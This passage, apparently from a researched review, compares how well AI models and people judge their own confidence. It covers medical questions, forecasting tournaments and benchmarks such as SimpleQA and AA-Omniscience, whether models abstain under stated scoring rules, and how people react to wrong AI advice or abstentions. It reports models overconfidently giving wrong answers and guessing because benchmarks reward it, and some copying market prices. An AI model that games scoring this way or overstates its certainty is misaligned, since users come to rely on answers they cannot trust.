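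People's estimates didn't always improve either. They got 11.5 of the 22 trivia questions right, but afterwards they estimated 9.7, fewer than they could expect from guessing. Claude Haiku was the only model whose estimates improved in both of its studies. Cash and colleagues suggest that most models failed to revise their estimates sensibly because they lack cues people have, such as the feeling of struggling to remember something.

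People and models often had similar resolution. On the sketches, the ROC area was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. On the trivia questions, it was 0.50 for people, no better than chance, and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet. On the university questions, neither people nor any model got above 0.58, so their confidence was too weak a guide to which questions they should answer.

Cash and colleagues tested these models between late 2023 and March 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The people were online volunteers, not experts, and earned a cent or two for each right answer. Cash and colleagues say a comparison with domain experts might be fairer, because companies release only their best models.

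### Accurate models that approve their own mistakes

A model's confidence can track its accuracy even if the model has no information about its own abilities, because some questions are hard for everyone. In the sketch study, ChatGPT and the human participants were confident about many of the same drawings. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models' confidence reflects their own abilities beyond this shared difficulty. They collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 leading models on six benchmarks. When they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed.

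These results suggest that when one model is confident about an obscure botany question and another isn't, the confident one is hardly more likely to be right. Mathematics looked like an exception only because some models tried to solve the problems before saying whether they could. Someone who uses a single model can still benefit from a warning that a question is hard, but the results suggest that sending each question to whichever model is most confident would help little.

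A model's self-knowledge can also vary from task to task. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence matched its accuracy moderately well on one set of questions. On a different set, which had twelve factual questions, it gave a confidence of 100 eleven times and 95 once, whether or not it was right.

In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne compared 12 frontier models with 460 people on the same seven tasks, which test whether they can monitor their uncertainty, act on it (for example, by abstaining or changing strategy) and update from feedback. Accuracy did not predict self-knowledge, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors.

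Petrova and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gave usable signals of confidence but did not act on them sensibly. Only one combined good calibration with rational betting on its answers. People also failed to act on what they knew, but they were too afraid of losses, whereas the models were overconfident. People's one clear advantage was noticing when a question needed clarification. The team announced these findings ahead of a preprint and without human scores, so the announcement shows the direction of the differences but not their size.

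### How sure are models of wrong medical answers?

Like physicians, AI models often give wrong medical answers with nearly as much confidence as right ones. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 medical licensing exam questions, each worded three ways. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The table gives average confidence on right and wrong answers.

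| Test | Model | When right | When wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions | Average of 12 models | 76.1% | 74.4% | 1.7 |
| Licensing questions | Llama-3-70B | 59.5% | 53.6% | 5.9 |
| Licensing questions | GPT-4o | 64.4% | 59.0% | 5.4 |
| Licensing questions | Qwen2-7B | 74.5% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Heart recordings | ChatGPT | 75.1% | 72.7% | 2.4 |
| Heart recordings | Gemini | 93.9% | 92.7% | 1.2 |

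Even GPT-4o's confidence gap between right and wrong answers is too small to be very useful. Its ratings varied by about 15 points within each group, so a right answer would be rated higher than a wrong one only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o was also underconfident, averaging 63% confidence with 74% accuracy. Several weaker models were far more confident than accurate, so a patient who trusted the most confident model would often have picked a bad one.

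Newer models are better calibrated, at least on average. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions from 20 medical specialties. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest calibration error, at 6.0 points, followed by GPT-5 at 6.3. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude but had a calibration error of 9.4 points, and GPT-4o had the largest, at 12.7.

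A small calibration error is easier to achieve when most answers are right, and it doesn't guarantee resolution. A large error doesn't necessarily mean many confident mistakes, because a model that is always right and always gives 90% confidence has an error of 10 points, although Boie and colleagues say that an error of that size implies at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten decisions.

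Averages can also hide poor calibration in particular areas. In Boie and colleagues' study, the average error across models was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one model was right every time in most test conditions, with confidence of about 75% to 85%. When signs of Alzheimer's disease conflicted with signs of depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, but its average confidence was still 73%. Nine trials are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show how a generally cautious model can be overconfident about a particular kind of patient.

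Specialist questions seem to cause a similar problem. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that a model's confidence was nearly random on specialist-level questions with ten possible answers. Five methods of correcting the scores failed, since recalibrating scores can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tests on easier exams may therefore make a model's confidence look more useful than it would be to a specialist with a difficult patient.

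These studies do not show whether models judge their medical answers better than doctors judge their own. Omar et al., Boie et al. and Bentegeac et al. did not ask doctors to rate their confidence on the same questions. The study of heart recordings included physicians, but its analysis of AI confidence covered only ChatGPT and Gemini.

In the nearest comparison, which uses different cases, Kuhn's general-practice residents, without feedback, rated their right diagnoses 1.2 points higher than their wrong ones on a scale from 1 to 9. That gap is 15% of the scale's range, larger than any in the table. But the residents were diagnosing difficult written cases, not choosing from a list of answers, and they may have used the scale differently. A proper test would give doctors and models the same patients and ask both for a probability.

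### Forecasters and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. Questions in spring 2026 included whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and how many cars Tesla would deliver. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

To compare the two groups, Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions. A score of zero means the groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table includes the latest results, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

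| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals and the bots scored almost the same in both 2026 tournaments, though that doesn't prove they were equally good. In spring, on 99 shared questions, the results were compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

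The best individual people still outscored the best individual bots. In spring, the top professional averaged 25.3 points per question against other forecasters, while the top-ranked bot averaged 20.5. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, but only four did by summer. Some of these differences are luck, because each ranking depends on a limited number of questions.

The top-ranked bot in spring ran several news searches, consulted AI models and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus also entered simpler bots, most of which used one model with a standard prompt and a news service. Only one of these, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. A chatbot's answer to a question about the chance of an election result probably won't be as accurate as the winning systems' forecasts.

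People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people had finished first and second in the latest completed cup and an AI system third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20 a bot led the summer cup with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. Those standings were not final, and de Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting bots.

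### Has AI caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers a better-known but less direct comparison with humans. It uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reported in July 2026 that the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall with 69.3, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.094.

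Several AI systems scored close enough to the superforecasters that the difference could be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The Cassi system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. *The copier line* reports scores on those questions of 76.6 for the Cassi system, 75.6 for the superforecasters, and 70.9 for copying the market price.

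But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and did not work in teams, although teamwork usually improves their forecasts. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a reason to defend them, but these are real limits on the comparison. Good Judgment also points out that some models copy the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions. A copied price may be a good forecast, but it is weak evidence of how well the model judges its own uncertainty.

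Overall scores also don't show whether people or AI systems are better calibrated, because they combine calibration with resolution. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tries to separate the two using 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The paper says that superforecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20 and have calibration errors of only 3 to 5 points. But the superforecasters did not answer these 300 questions, and if the questions were harder than usual, the comparison makes Claude look worse than it should.

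A forecasting system can also be better calibrated than the models inside it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by searching for evidence, combining several forecasts and then applying a statistical correction for the models' known biases. Users get a better probability, but some of the calibration comes from the correction rather than the models' own judgement.

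## Do AI systems abstain when the stated rule says they should?

The leading AI systems usually abstain more when a rule tells them that mistakes are costly, but not by the right amount. Small open models hardly respond to the size of the penalty. To follow a confidence threshold, a system needs some sense of its own reliability, and it must also compare its confidence with the threshold and decline the questions that fall short.

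### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers to two stages of a model's development. One is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They prove that the model would make errors even if the text contained none, because writing only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. If two usually small terms are ignored, the model's error rate when writing statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting an equal mix of valid statements and plausible errors.

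Sorting correct statements from errors is easy for spelling because it follows patterns, but hard for birthdays because they are arbitrary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the same capitals appear many times.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays, but developers judge models mainly by tests that give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions could score "I don't know" lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

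They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. Scoring by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

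The change also suggests that GPT-5-mini had been declining the right questions. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but only about 6 more correctly, a success rate below 10% on the added questions.

The link between test scores and guessing is still partly an inference. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they know how developers use scores, but the paper reports no case in which changing a test changed how a company trained its models.

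### Four leading models under a stated rule

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal to state the scoring rule with each question. They asked four leading models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without a rule and then with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives the results per 100 questions. The first three columns are for questions without a rule and follow from the published scores. The last two compare scores at the 0.5 threshold, where a wrong answer loses 1 point.

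| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 7 | 14 |

Stating the rule raised all four models' scores, and with one exception the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they still answered too often. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at 0.75 means fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

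People fail this test too. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's Haifa study scored below zero on the recall questions with a penalty of 10, and the experienced physicians in Friedman's study would have scored below zero with a penalty of 3.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. With no rule stated, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% and its right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check because accuracy falls by 10 points. But if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, the check raises the score from 43 to 52 points per 100 questions.

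When the rule was stated, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is partly due to the study's design, because at that penalty the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This technique differs from the one that lowered accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is limited because few users state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash won't specify a penalty for a wrong diagnosis. A test with a stated rule measures whether a model can follow the rule, but not whether it can work out for itself how much a mistake would matter.

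### What GPT-4o does with its confidence

A model could abstain because a question looks hard or concerns an obscure topic, without using its own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions that they had converted to multiple choice. Each model first had to pick one of four options, and the researchers calculated its confidence from its word probabilities. The researchers then gave it the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

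GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, by adding or subtracting a pattern that distinguished its confident answers from its unsure ones. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence the most and on 7.0% when they raised it the most.

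The accuracy of Gemma's answers changed much less, falling from 59.2% at the lowest confidence to 53.7% at the highest. The adjustment made Gemma more or less likely to answer in general, but added no information about which answers were wrong.

GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to decline. It was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Koriat and Goldsmith's students, who started at almost the same accuracy on their five-option questions, reached 84.4% by skipping only 45%. The two groups answered different questions, and the researchers warned GPT-4o that some of its questions might have no right answer, although they all had one. That warning may have led it to decline some questions it could have answered.

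Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o, at a stage when it had not been given a threshold, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. A threshold of 77% implies that a mistake is a little over three times as bad as a right answer is good. But the estimate depends on which variables the statistical analysis includes. The published coefficients for an analysis with confidence alone put the point at about 56%, which implies that a mistake is only 1.3 times as bad as a right answer is good.

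The researchers then told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. Their analysis describes the point at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain by

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

where C is its confidence as a percentage. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T = C. Solving for C gives the confidence that GPT-4o needed at each stated threshold.

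| Stated threshold | Confidence GPT-4o needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 99% |

GPT-4o was too cautious at every threshold in the table. When the stated threshold rose by 10 points, the threshold it actually applied rose by only about 5.6. The Haifa students under-reacted to about the same degree, raising their criterion by 23 points when the ideal change was 41.

Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in this experiment when told to use a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model following the instruction would never have abstained. GPT-4o may have abstained so often because the instruction described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice. Asking for that advice would be sensible if the instruction hadn't set a threshold.

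Other models responded differently. DeepSeek's own threshold changed by almost one point for each point change in the stated threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 other wordings and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

### Wording can matter more than the threshold

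Moon's experiment separates the effect of the wording from that of the threshold. It tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of training, on 500 short trivia questions. Half the prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, and the other half added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
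|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point with the line and slightly reduced it without the line. Because models given the line abstained about as often when the threshold was only 0.5, the 91% doesn't show that they were following a strict rule.

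Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9, unless the instruction itself changes the model's confidence. Without the extra line, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of the questions on average, with a range of 1% to 40% across models.

A model that gave all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would be correct to abstain at every threshold in the table. To rule out this explanation, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means switching exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it. They averaged 0.18 on an abstract version with no question or answer, so some of them could partly apply the rule but didn't when deciding whether to give a real answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored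 0.46 and 0.31 when Moon supplied the probability, yet they also barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

These models are much smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, which did abstain more as the threshold rose. But Moon cites two studies that found similar problems in larger models. In one, leading models declined more questions as the stated penalty grew, but their choices did not maximise their scores. In the other, abstention hardly changed with the penalty.

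A developer can avoid the problem by applying the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used graded examples to convert its reply into a probability, and withheld the answer if that probability was below the threshold. With this method, coverage can't rise as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7%, got 82% of those right, and scored lower overall.

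The method needs graded examples that resemble the new questions. When Moon used examples from one trivia collection to set the probabilities for a harder one, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than declining every question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a similar limit in people, whose calibration training carried over only partly to other tasks.

### Training models to follow a threshold

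Developers can also reward abstention during training. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, trains a model with a penalty for wrong answers. According to Moon's summary, models trained for one specific penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside, but a single model that had to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly. Moon also cites a reinforcement learning study in which decisions remained insensitive to the stated threshold, and another in which models could end up abstaining on everything.

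Training for a single penalty may be enough for a tool with one purpose, such as an app that checks whether two medicines interact. A general chatbot gets pub quiz questions and medical questions from the same person, so it needs to change its threshold from one question to the next.

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, to abstain when a stated rule said it should. In the training examples, Moon instructed the model to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above a stated threshold, either 0.5 or 0.9. Moon then tested it at thresholds not used in training, and later trained a second version on four thresholds.

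| Stated threshold | Coverage, trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | Coverage, trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The model trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, though it should have answered more. The model trained on four thresholds got the order right, but it also had 50% more training examples, which may have helped. At a threshold of 0.75, neither model did clearly better than declining every question.

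The models' learned caution was also easy to undo. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", coverage at a threshold of 0.75 jumped to about 93% in both versions. A user who only wanted a short answer would have removed nearly all of the caution.

The same training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, the model lost about 5 points per 100 questions before training and gained about 9 after it. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because it comes from a single training run and 500 questions.

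### What a hallucination rate measures

The most prominent current test that penalises wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025). It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models can't look up the answers. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which sets the threshold for answering at 0.5. When the test came out in November 2025, the company reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

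Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version without the questions that had become too easy, had these leaders at the start of November 2026:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

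Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly. The 4.2% hallucination rate reported for Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't match these results and may be a mix-up with Argon.

Argon's net score was no higher than 46, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Its low rate doesn't make it the most knowledgeable model.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. It is easy to mistake for the error rate on answered questions, which divides the same wrong answers by all the answers given. Carbon's two published figures are enough to convert one into the other. If R is the share right and W the share wrong, then

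R − W = 0.54 and W = 0.11 × (1 − R)

Solving these gives about 58.5% right and 4.5% wrong, which leaves 37% unanswered or partly answered. The next table gives the same breakdown for Fable 5.1, using its accuracy and net score, and for the fingerprint examiners in the 2022 study.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fingerprint examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 58.5% | 68% | 68% |
| Wrong | 4.5% | 22% | 1% |
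| Unanswered | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% | 3% |
| Error rate on answered questions | 7% | 24% | 1.4% |

Setting Carbon's 11% beside the examiners' 1.4% would exaggerate the difference, because the comparable figure for Carbon is 7%. Using Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% would be more misleading, since it could suggest that most of its answers are wrong when about three quarters are right. Even the converted figures don't show whether the models or the examiners are better at judging when to answer, because answering trivia questions and comparing fingerprints are different tasks.

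A hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Carbon now declines to answer 37 of every 100 questions. If it learned the answers to 20 of those and made no new mistakes, its error rate on answered questions would fall from 7% to 5%. But its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to 21%, because the same wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it did not get right.

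The shares of right and wrong answers are more useful, because anyone can apply their own penalty. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 points and Carbon scores 58.5. Carbon leads once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point, and at a penalty of 3 points, it scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. These totals assume neither model would change its answers if it knew the penalty.

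The company's overall ranking now includes this test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on it a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This partly meets the call by Kalai and colleagues for the main rankings, not just specialist tests, to penalise errors.

### Questions that have no answer

Unlike SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, whose questions have right answers, AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain on questions that have none. Kalai and colleagues quote such a question from another benchmark. It describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The story gives no evidence of who did it, so the right response is that nobody can tell.

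When a question can't be answered, any response other than abstaining is wrong, so a model should abstain whatever the penalty for errors. The hard part is noticing that the question can't be answered, rather than judging the limits of the model's own knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do badly at this.

A model might do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, it could recognize that the bombing question has no answer but still invent a birthday for an obscure politician. Fingerprint examiners also make these two judgements separately, setting aside unusable prints before they compare any.

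## What do people do when an AI abstains, and when it answers wrongly?

A wrong answer from an AI does harm only if someone acts on it, and an abstention does harm only if the person then does worse than they would have with the answer. In experiments, people often follow wrong advice and can become much more confident when they do. When the AI abstained, clinicians did nearly as well as they did without AI, but they made different mistakes.

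### Clinicians with wrong advice and with none

Researchers who estimate how well doctors would work with an AI that sometimes abstains often assume that when it does, doctors behave as if it did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Most were physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each clinician judged nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, rating how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) were each contributing. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

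The clinicians judged the first three cases alone. For the other six, an AI system gave a score for each possible cause. The researchers had picked out 28 of the system's 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. About half of the clinicians saw the 28 predictions with all the others, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place. The table covers only the judgements those 28 predictions applied to.

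| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses right | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Treatments right | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| False alarms, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, when it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and withholding it recovered most of the loss. But when clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they missed more conditions and raised fewer false alarms than they did with no AI. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but missed treatments, such as antibiotics for pneumonia, rose by about 35%, which was statistically significant.

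How much it helps to withhold wrong advice therefore depends on how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm. Consider 100 judgements where the condition is present and 100 where it is absent. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the total harm is 66 with no AI, 87 with wrong advice and 67 with the advice withheld, so withholding removes nearly all the added harm. If a missed diagnosis is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the total is 222 with no AI, 263 with wrong advice and 251 with the advice withheld, so withholding removes less than a third of the added harm.

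Clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention to mean that the condition was absent, even though they first had to confirm that they understood it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the causes still shown came to mind more easily than the hidden one. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained, and this perceived difficulty may have changed how they reasoned.

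The AI was still useful overall. On the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right, clinicians' accuracy rose from 80% to about 85% whether or not the AI abstained elsewhere. Weighted by size, the two sets together give an accuracy of roughly 77% with no AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the worst ones hidden. The last figure is close to a best case, because the researchers chose which predictions to hide after checking them against the true diagnoses. A real system would have to use its own confidence to identify likely errors.

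### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

People can also protect themselves from an unreliable adviser by abstaining. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether they do in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to an AI's answers.

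The results show how people respond to advice that is wrong but sounds plausible. They don't measure how often AI advice misleads people in general, because the researchers chose questions that this AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong. Newer models answered many of them correctly.

In one experiment, "I don't know" fell from 44% of responses without the AI to 3% with it. In the other four, when no money was at stake, it fell from between 17% and 36% to between 1% and 6%. Across the experiments without payment, the share of questions people got right fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right on their own. One experiment also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

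Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table gives results from the two in which a reminder of the payment appeared with every question.

| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
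| AI on request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paid participants who could ask for the AI's answer got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. Payment did make people ask for the AI's answer less often, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3.

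Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which the threshold stays the same and confidence rises above it. When the penalty equals the reward, the ideal threshold is 50%. Participants who had both the AI and the payment reported an average confidence of 74, so answering made sense given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe the AI.

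The two explanations call for different remedies. If AI advice lowers people's threshold for answering, higher stakes or a reminder that "I don't know" is acceptable might help. If it inflates their confidence, they need a better indication of when the AI is likely to be wrong. None of the five experiments included an AI that said it was unsure, so they can't show how many participants would have declined to answer if it had.

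### Judging the AI and judging oneself

Readers are poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even when the model's own probabilities separate them fairly well. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people read answers and explanations from three models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The ROC area, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' word probabilities but only 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

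One reason is that readers respond to features that have little to do with accuracy. When the researchers varied the length of the explanations, longer ones made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Wording also strongly affected readers' confidence, which fell with "I am not sure" and rose with "I am sure." Among responses whose wording happened to match the model's own confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but the method would work for any model with useful internal confidence.

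Judging the AI more accurately did not help participants give better answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and most lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the AI's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can check it, ask somebody else or leave the question open.

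People also need to know how good their own judgment is. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, asked 732 people to judge from photographs of faces whether each person was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and the researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

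Without help, people were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI's estimates raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. But 68% of those who had the AI's help would have done better by following it every time. Most people were overconfident when working alone. More confident people did worse on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, while less confident people did worse on photographs where it was wrong.

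Among people of equal ability, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI help. An improvement of one standard deviation in calibration added 1.4 points to the gain. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, at nearly 10 points. The researchers did not assign calibration at random, so some other trait may explain part of this. But among people of equal ability who never had the AI's help, those with better calibration were not significantly more accurate.

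The least able people also tended to be the worst calibrated. AI help narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and a simulation suggests the reduction would have been 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. Poor calibration is a concern in medicine too, since physicians' confidence is often a weak guide to which of their diagnoses are wrong.

### How people take an abstention

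People like abstentions even less than answers they suspect are wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to rate 18 replies each. Depending on their group, people saw zero, two or four abstentions, and half of the remaining answers were false. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with abstentions, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

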